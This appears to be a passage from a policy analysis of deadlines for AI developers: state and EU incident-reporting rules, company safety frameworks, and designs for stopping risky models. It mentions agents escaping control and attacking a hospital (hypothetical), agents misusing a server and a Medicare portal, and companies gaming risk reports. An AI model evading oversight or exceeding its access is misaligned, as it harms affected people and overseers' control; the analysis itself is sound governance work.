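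Because of the second trigger, a company can't postpone the deadline simply by not making the determination, whereas Anthropic can do so with the 30-day deadline for internal models in its own policy. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident. SB 53 does not define the word, so a company might argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished its analysis.

New York law therefore comes close to setting a deadline for one decision, because a company must decide whether it has an incident to report within three days of learning the main facts. The deadline does not apply to deciding whether to stop using the model or whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

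Every three months, large developers must also send New York a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can use a different schedule only if the state office agrees, whereas in California they can choose any reasonable schedule as long as they tell the state in writing. The New York office can add reporting requirements by regulation, for example about what a company learned after an incident.

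According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such rule. Even the original ban would have depended on the developer's own determination and applied only to release, so a company could have kept using a dangerous model internally.

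Under the amended law, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, however dangerous the model is. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one. For violations such as failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

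### The European Union's deadlines

The EU regulates a model from an earlier stage. *Article 52* of the AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission that a general-purpose model has reached the level of computing power or capability that the Act associates with systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale. The two weeks can begin before the model reaches that level, as soon as the company knows that it will.

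Most of the other deadlines come from the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules for these models took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

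| Duty under the Code | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Approve a safety framework | Within 4 weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least 2 weeks before release |
| Give the framework, or an update to it, to the AI Office | Within 5 business days of approving it |
| Give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains the model's risks and safeguards | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith |
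| Update the Model Report for the company's most capable models | At least every 6 months, with some exceptions |
| Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | Within 5 business days of approving it |
| Assess whether the framework is adequate and the company is following it | At least every 12 months after release |

These deadlines mainly serve the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The public receives only summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. If outside testers follow a company's disclosure procedure, the company generally can't block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

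The five-day limits for sending documents to the AI Office begin once the company has approved them, so they do not limit how long approval takes. The company should update the Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" if new evidence undermines its reasons for accepting a model's risks. The Code is stricter if the company itself changes a model in a way that requires an update, because the company must then finish a full risk assessment and the new report before it releases the change.

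A company that uses the extra 15 business days must immediately give the AI Office an interim report explaining why it is going ahead with the release. The detailed test results can follow about three weeks after customers start using the model, so the AI Office could find a mistake in them only after the release.

Incident reports have deadlines that depend on the type of harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
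- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

Each initial deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code allows companies to depart from the initial deadlines in exceptional circumstances, which it doesn't define.

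These deadlines are separate from the Commission's draft guidance on reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the guidance does not cover the duty of systemic-risk model developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code specifies how many days these developers have to report.

The Code's five-day category fits the incidents of 2026 better than California's or New York's definition because it doesn't require anyone to be injured. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. If the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach, a report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI took at least 10 days to tell the Australian government about its agents' access to a Medicare portal, at least twice as long as the Code allows for reporting a serious breach. However, the Code requires reports to the AI Office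 and, where applicable, national authorities, so it would not necessarily have helped Australia.

### Holding a model back

The Code's rule on acceptable risk is the clearest case of the law limiting more than reporting. Companies that sign the Code "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The rule therefore covers training and internal use, where the companies' own frameworks have the fewest gates.

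The rule sets no deadline, but it can limit the harm from a slow decision better than a deadline would. A company should not use a new model until it has judged the model's risks acceptable, however long the assessment takes. It must also act before going ahead if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. The Code lists three responses: restricting or withdrawing the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and repeating the risk assessment.

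The Code is less clear about what happens when a worrying result appears after a company has accepted the risks. Suppose a company approves internal use of a model in January, and a test in March suggests that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks. The Code requires companies to assess risks continuously, but it doesn't say that the January judgement lapses on the day of the test. Managers could argue that the judgement still stands while they investigate. That argument weakens as the evidence grows, because companies have a duty to act on foreseeable risk, but it is unclear exactly when they would have to stop using the model.

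Companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must define measurable risk levels, include a safety margin and justify both to the AI Office. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities and for attackers who get past the safeguards. Companies must also estimate when they will first have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. That forecast could help them build safeguards early, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.

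If the AI Office disagrees with a company's judgement, the Commission can intervene under the EU AI Act. *Article 91* lets it demand documents and requires it to set a deadline for the answer. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission request safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

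In these cases a regulator, rather than the company, can set a date. But the Commission must first learn of the problem, and it may hold talks with the company before requesting anything. The powers to restrict, withdraw and recall apply to models on the market, so they would do little about a model that only the developer's staff use. California's and New York's laws give the state no comparable power to restrict a model because of its risk.

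### A serious incident on day 0

At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, staff at a large developer learn that one of its agents escaped their control over the weekend and attacked a hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. They have already shut the agent down, so it poses no further danger. The company operates in California and New York and has signed the EU's Code.

| Rule | Due date | Day |
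|---|---|---|
| New York: incident report | Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | 3 |
| EU Code: report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 March | 5 |
| EU Code: report of a death | Thursday 11 March | 10 |
| California: incident report | Tuesday 16 March | 15 |
| EU Code: first update, if the company reported on day 5 and has not resolved the incident | Saturday 3 April | 33 |
| Any of the three: decision on whether to keep using the model | No date | None |

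If the agent were still running and endangering other patients, both states would require a warning to a suitable authority by 09:00 on 2 March. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the EU report would be due on 3 March.

The dates are less certain if the evidence is unclear. Suppose the first logs suggest that the agent caused the attack, but staff confirm it only on 21 March, day 20. The company might argue that it discovered the incident that day and had until 5 April to tell California. In New York, the report would still be due on 4 March if the logs supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The EU's deadlines would also run from 1 March if the logs showed that the agent was reasonably likely to have been involved.

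The first EU report must include what the company has done, or intends to do, in response, so someone has to consider this by day 5. The company can still answer that it has not decided, and it can keep using other copies of the same model internally unless it concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable.

The reporting periods in all three laws also depend on someone noticing the incident. If no one had read the logs until June, the periods would normally have begun in June.

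### The companies' compliance documents

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a voluntary promise can become a legal obligation. Developers can make their existing framework the legal document or write a separate one. OpenAI wrote a separate one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code.

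It covers some dangers that the Preparedness Framework doesn't track as separate categories, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they will get around oversight.

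The document says that the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The Preparedness Framework does not include them as overseers. OpenAI does not explain whether they can stop a release or when they must be told about one. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who approves deployments. OpenAI uses the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations in its written reasons for accepting a model's risks, but only "as available and appropriate".

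OpenAI's document sets no deadline for decisions. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to the document within 30 days and to assessing it at least every 12 months. It promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines" but does not list those deadlines. An internal plan for safety incidents sets out how staff judge severity and whom they notify, but OpenAI gives no times for these steps.

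OpenAI's condition for skipping a six-monthly update is also slightly looser than the EU's. Under the Code, a company can skip an update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed. OpenAI says it can skip one if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. If OpenAI connected a model to new tools without retraining it, staff might decide that its capabilities were materially the same, while the AI Office might expect an update.

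OpenAI has no rule for which of its two frameworks prevails if they differ. It says that the two together describe its practices, and it presents the newer one as applying relevant parts of the older one, the Preparedness Framework, to specific legal duties. In many cases OpenAI could follow the stricter of the two. Differences matter more for enforcement, because SB 53's penalty covers the document that a company has adopted as its legal framework. If OpenAI released a model without consulting the Safety Advisory Group, California would have to argue that the newer framework's reference to the Preparedness Framework made the group's review part of the legal framework.

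California could also argue that OpenAI had misled the public. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, even outside the framework the law requires. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely described its plans and later changed them would probably not be in violation.

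Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the policy, such as the 30-day deadline for internal models, is therefore harder for California to enforce than one in the compliance framework.

The Code could make the companies' decisions clearer to regulators without making them clearer to the public. Companies must give the AI Office an unredacted framework that describes who is responsible for managing risk. The European Union suggests having a board committee oversee risk management and making at least one senior executive, who does not also run research or product development, responsible for monitoring risk. Companies can divide the work differently, but this arrangement would separate these roles more than Anthropic's policy does.

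Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework repeats some of the Code's language about responsibilities, and the AI Office may know which people or committees the public version does not name. The AI Office can also ask companies for records of their key decisions about risk. If those records include dates, officials could work out how long a determination took.

### Outside audits

A regulator that relies on a company's own reports may not find out when the company breaks its commitments. An early version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The California State Assembly said the late start would give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require audits, only that developers describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and how far third parties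 were involved in testing each new model.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a company's internal records with its published framework and find, for example, that staff had skipped a required review. But if the framework sets no deadline for a decision, a review that took six months would not count as a breach.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

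## Should frameworks set decision deadlines?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no limit on how long they may take to decide what to do about a model that may be dangerous. Writing a useful deadline is harder than just setting one, because it has to speed up the decision without making it worse, and a company must not be able to meet it simply by carrying on as before.

### What the framework scores show

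Stelling and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of how little companies commit to in their frameworks. They drew their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher first scored governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

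| Framework | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 75% | 54% |

A company that copied its peers' best governance provisions would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, a wider gap than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. A decision deadline is one such governance practice, since a company can name a person and a date without inventing a new test.

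They also found that most companies qualify their most significant actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "as appropriate". Outsiders therefore can't predict what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it did what it promised.

The scores are partly out of date. Anthropic's 49% is for version 2.2, which still had the one-month target for testing and deciding. Anthropic has since dropped that target but given the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) more power over outside reviews, so its score could now be higher or lower. The OpenAI text that Stelling and colleagues describe matches version 2. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting that version. The Google framework they describe appears to be version 3.0, because they credit it with covering harmful manipulation. Google added a paragraph on governance in version 3.1 but named nobody in it, so its 12%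 would probably not rise by much.

A high score would not prove that a provision works, because Stelling and colleagues checked only whether frameworks describe a process. They note that a company could set its capability thresholds so high that no model would reach them. It could also set a decision deadline so long that it has no effect. Companies also don't always keep their commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

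### The case against deadlines

Tests of dangerous abilities tend to underestimate models, because evaluators can only report what they got a model to do. Getting a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, takes skill and time, so evaluators who run out of time will probably miss some of what it can do. A hurried decision is therefore more likely to clear a dangerous model than to flag a harmless one as dangerous.

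If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts, evaluators who have time for only one attempt will usually see it fail. If they make ten independent attempts, they will see at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An attacker who can make ten attempts has the same 89% chance of succeeding at least once, but the company has based its decision on a single attempt.

In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and letting the model reason step by step. It also wrote that, after finishing tests three days late, it had doubled its three-month testing interval "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk, but concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking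 of its compliance.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra supports the same argument. OpenAI took 25 days to announce its determination and built a better test in that time. A 14-day limit could have forced it to rely on the weaker test.

Deadlines can also change what people do before the review period starts. If recording a finding gives the chief executive (CEO) 14 days to act, a tester with an unclear result has a reason to rerun the test before recording anything, or to mention the result to a colleague without writing it down. If the evidence is still unclear on day 14, when the CEO must decide, they may let work continue because pausing it would cost the company more. The company would then have an official clearance based on weak evidence, which staff may find harder to challenge than an open question.

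### Why the missed interval proves less than it seems

Anthropic's three-month interval was for testing, and the company's account mentions no worrying result awaiting a decision. A company can test every six months and still promise to act within two weeks of a bad result.

Doubling the interval was also a large change to make in response to a three-day delay on an interval of about 90 days. United States nuclear plants face a similar problem with periodic equipment tests, and their licences generally allow a test to run late by up to a quarter of its interval, so a test due every 92 days can be up to 23 days late. With a similar allowance, Anthropic would have met its original schedule with weeks to spare.

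The argument about ambiguous evidence is stronger, but it mainly concerns the determination. Developers can decide separately, on poor evidence, what to do with the model in the meantime, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra in August. A framework could set a deadline for that interim decision and give evaluators as long as they need for the determination.

### The case for deadlines

A model already in training or internal use stays active while the company deliberates. Stopping it would set back the company's research and releases right away, while most of the benefit would go to people outside the company. Busy executives tend to postpone such decisions, so delays can occur even when everyone acts in good faith.

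OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. A deadline shared by all developers would reduce this disadvantage, but a deadline in one company's framework would not.

When a decision deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. It needs to start from an event that managers cannot easily put off, such as a score above a mark fixed in advance, an alert from a monitor or a written warning from an employee. The event only has to show that someone should now decide, even if it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's 30-day disclosure deadline, by contrast, starts only after the company makes its own determination.

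### Testing a fixed period

The effect of a deadline depends on what happens if nobody is ready to decide by then. For example, the hypothetical company that got a worrying cyberattack result on 1 March needs until 2 May, 62 days later, to determine whether its model has crossed the threshold. Its engineers use the model every day during that time.

In the simplest design, the CEO must decide within 14 days of the finding, by 15 March, whether to continue, restrict or stop using the model. By then the experts have finished one round of tests and still disagree.

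If the CEO stops the model, staff will have used it for 14 days after the finding. If the CEO decides to continue until the evidence is clearer, the company has met its deadline and the model may stay in use for all 62 days. If the CEO makes no decision, the company has broken its policy, but the engineers can still open the model on 16 March.

A fixed decision period forces someone to take responsibility by a known date, and employees, directors or a regulator can check whether that happened. The company could strengthen it by requiring written reasons for continuing and allowing only one extension. It suits decisions where the model is already being withheld, such as a release that needs board approval, because nobody is exposed to the model during the delay. It gives too little protection when the model is in daily use and the CEO is undecided.

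### Testing a default stop

In the second design, use of the model ends on 15 March unless a named person has approved continuing it. The exposure therefore ends after 14 days even if the CEO hasn't decided. After that, the company loses work every day until it finishes the review, so it has a commercial reason to finish. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its engineers is a similar default.

Whether a stop is worth its cost can be written as a simple comparison:

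p × h > c

Here *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *h* is the expected harm from each day of use if it is, and *c* is the cost of each day without it. Suppose *h* is $200 million and *c* is $4 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if *p* is above 2%. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, stopping benefits the company only if *p* is above 20%. If *p* is 10%, the company would therefore gain by continuing, even though society would gain if it stopped. The default matters most in cases like this, where leaving the choice to the company gives the wrong result.

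These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate *h* with much confidence for a real model. A default stop also halts harmless models when a finding is a false alarm. If the company records 20 findings a year, 19 of them false alarms, and each false alarm stops a model for 48 days (the time from 15 March to 2 May), it loses 912 days of use across its models. Managers would soon raise the score needed to count as a finding.

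A company can reduce this problem by stopping only the dangerous uses. In the invented case, it could remove the model's network access and ability to run code but let engineers keep using it for reading and writing. OpenAI did something similar with Astra.

### How nuclear plants do it

Nuclear plants in the United States have used default stops for decades. A plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running and, for each failure, what operators must do and how long they have to do it. The times below come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors. Individual plants can have different limits.

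| Situation | What operators must do |
|---|---|
| One of two emergency diesel generators is out of service | Restore it within 72 hours |
| Both are out of service | Restore one within 2 hours |
| Either of those times runs out | Bring the reactor to hot standby within 6 hours and cold shutdown within 36 |
| A required system has failed and no listed action applies | Begin preparing to shut down within 1 hour; reach hot standby within 7 hours and cold shutdown within 37 |

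The generators power the cooling systems if the plant loses its connection to the grid. With one generator out, the plant can run for three days and then has a day and a half to reach cold shutdown. These deadlines apply without anyone having to prove that an accident is likely. The regulator and the plant agreed on them in advance, when no one was under pressure to keep that reactor running.

If the invented company allowed itself the same times, it would have to approve continued use or begin stopping by 4 March, and staff would have used the model for at most four and a half days after the finding. Just as the limit is shorter when two generators fail, the company could allow three days for a worrying test result but only two hours for an agent that has broken out of its test environment. It could also copy the last row of the table, which covers unforeseen failures. AI developers need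 such a rule at least as much, since they often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

The comparison fails partly because operators can usually find out whether a generator meets its requirements by running it, while no test shows as clearly whether a model could help with a catastrophic attack. Engineers can also base a 72-hour limit on long records of how often generators and power lines fail. AI developers have no comparable record of how often a worrying test result leads to harm, so any number of days they put in a framework would at first be a guess.

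Shutting down an AI model is also different from shutting down a reactor. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, but operators know what a safe state looks like and how to reach it. A developer can switch off its own copies of a model, but someone could still steal the weights, and nobody can recall weights that the developer has already published. Some of the developer's security systems may also depend on the model, so switching it off could weaken them.

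The largest difference is who controls the rules. An electricity company that wants another week with a broken generator has to ask the regulator, whose inspectors work at the plant. An AI developer writes its own framework and can change the deadline whenever it likes. The nuclear example therefore supports the design of a default stop, but it gives less reason to expect that a developer would follow a voluntary one the first time stopping was expensive.

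Even time limits at nuclear plants depend on someone recognising the problem. Under newer specifications, the period normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant doesn't meet a requirement. The operator decides this against written criteria, without waiting for the chief executive.

### Testing a power to stop first

The third design lets one named officer stop work immediately, with a review afterwards. In the invented case, the company's head of security sees the result on 1 March and suspends the model that day. The CEO and a board committee have until 15 March to review the suspension, and the model stays off unless both approve its return.

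If the officer acts, the exposure ends within hours. But if the model is then found to be harmless on 2 May, the company has lost 62 days of use, more than under either of the other two designs.

| Design | Days in use from finding to determination | Days lost if the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 62 | 0 |
| Fixed period, CEO chooses to continue | 62 | 0 |
| Fixed period, CEO chooses to stop | 14 | 48 |
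| Default stop, nobody approves | 14 | 48 |
| Officer stops on day 0, nobody approves a return | 0 | 62 |
| Officer does not act | 62 | 0 |

The two columns always add up to 62 because the table assumes that the determination takes the same amount of time in each case. In practice, a company that had lost the use of its model would probably put more people on the review.

An officer's power is useful only if the officer sees the danger and is willing to act. OpenAI's on-call staff knew in June that agents were misusing an internal server, and advised that the run did not have to stop. An officer whose salary and promotion depend on the CEO may hesitate to halt the company's most valuable project because of one test. Protection from dismissal would help, as would a rule letting the officer wait until the review to justify the stop.

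OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a related power over releases. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, which reproduces an Associated Press interview from 2025, describes it as a panel of four with authority to halt new AI systems. Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs it, said more modestly that the panel can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a condition of OpenAI's new corporate structure, and he can attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board. This gives the committee more standing than an ordinary employee. But part-time directors who may not learn of a problem until their next meeting are poorly placed to stop a model on the day the problem is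 found.

A government could hold the power instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the legislation Amodei outlined in November 2026 would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. This would reach further into a company than the European Commission's powers to restrict and recall models on the market. Companies would also have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train it or use it internally. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports requiring risk assessments and tests but doubts they would be effective. He expects that a company could game its risk report if it wanted to, and asks who would decide whether the report was good enough.

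The three designs work better together than alone. The officer can act in the first hours, when nobody else has read the evidence. A default stop is a backup over the following days, in case the officer hesitated or the CEO can't decide. The directors' later review needs only a fixed period, provided the model is already off or restricted. With all three, a framework would not need a deadline for the determination, so evaluators could take the time they need. It would still need a narrow definition of what may be stopped, or the company would weaken the rule after a few false alarms.

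### Waiting periods

Amodei has also proposed minimum waits rather than deadlines. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build its successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. For legislation, he recommended an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and Diario TI reports that a qualified agency could extend it. The legal wait would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, with an exception for safety work.

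This is a minimum delay before use, while a decision deadline is a maximum delay before a choice. The two can complement each other, because a model that is waiting does less harm if the company decides slowly. Suppose the invented company had finished its model on 20 February and had kept it out of AI research from that day:

| Length of wait | Last day of the wait | Stage of the company's review |
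|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6 March | Experts have had the finding for three days |
| 60 days | 21 April | Determination still 11 days away |
| 90 days | 21 May | Company acted on 17 May |

Only the 90-day wait would have covered the whole 77-day process. Even during that wait, the engineers could have used the model for work other than building its successors, including work that gave it a chance to attack computer systems. A waiting period by itself also ends on a set date, even if nobody has finished assessing the model. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and Anthropic may lengthen its own. Diario TI notes that he presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

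Some critics want a much firmer limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would spare companies from having to decide quickly whether such a model was safe enough to keep using, but someone would still have to decide whether the ban covered a given model.

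### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that all developers should stop at agreed points until they have shown that their safeguards are good enough. The idea first appeared in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for an industry standard with a first limit on development and a concrete achievement that would allow companies to go beyond it, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote more generally that progress beyond each successive threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". It wants the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model.

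Under the proposal, a company can't go on to build a more capable model until it has shown that its safeguards are sufficient. A slow decision therefore holds back the company itself, which reverses the usual effect and makes a decision deadline less necessary. Shared limits would also deal with the competitive problem, since rivals would have to stop at the same point.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. For a text of *N* tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is:

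L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that the models have not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that models gave the correct token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

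One clear advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that engineers can measure it during training, and the result does not depend on whether a committee is ready to call the model dangerous. A company would find it much harder to postpone reaching 0.70 than to postpone the committee's decision.

But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came after pre-training. Under a limit set just below GPT-4's score, that whole series of models could have passed without anyone having to show better safeguards. The other evaluations would have to detect such gains, which would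 bring back the disputes about ambiguous evidence.

Labs also use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief has made this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The same article reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. His proposal also doesn't specify who would verify that a company had reached the safety milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the plan for limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

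Even if developers shared thresholds, a company would still need its own rules for results that fall between two of them. If developers had agreed to stop when a score fell to 0.70, the invented company's score of 0.74 on 1 March would not trigger the limit. Its engineers could keep using the model on 2 March unless the company's own framework required someone to stop them.
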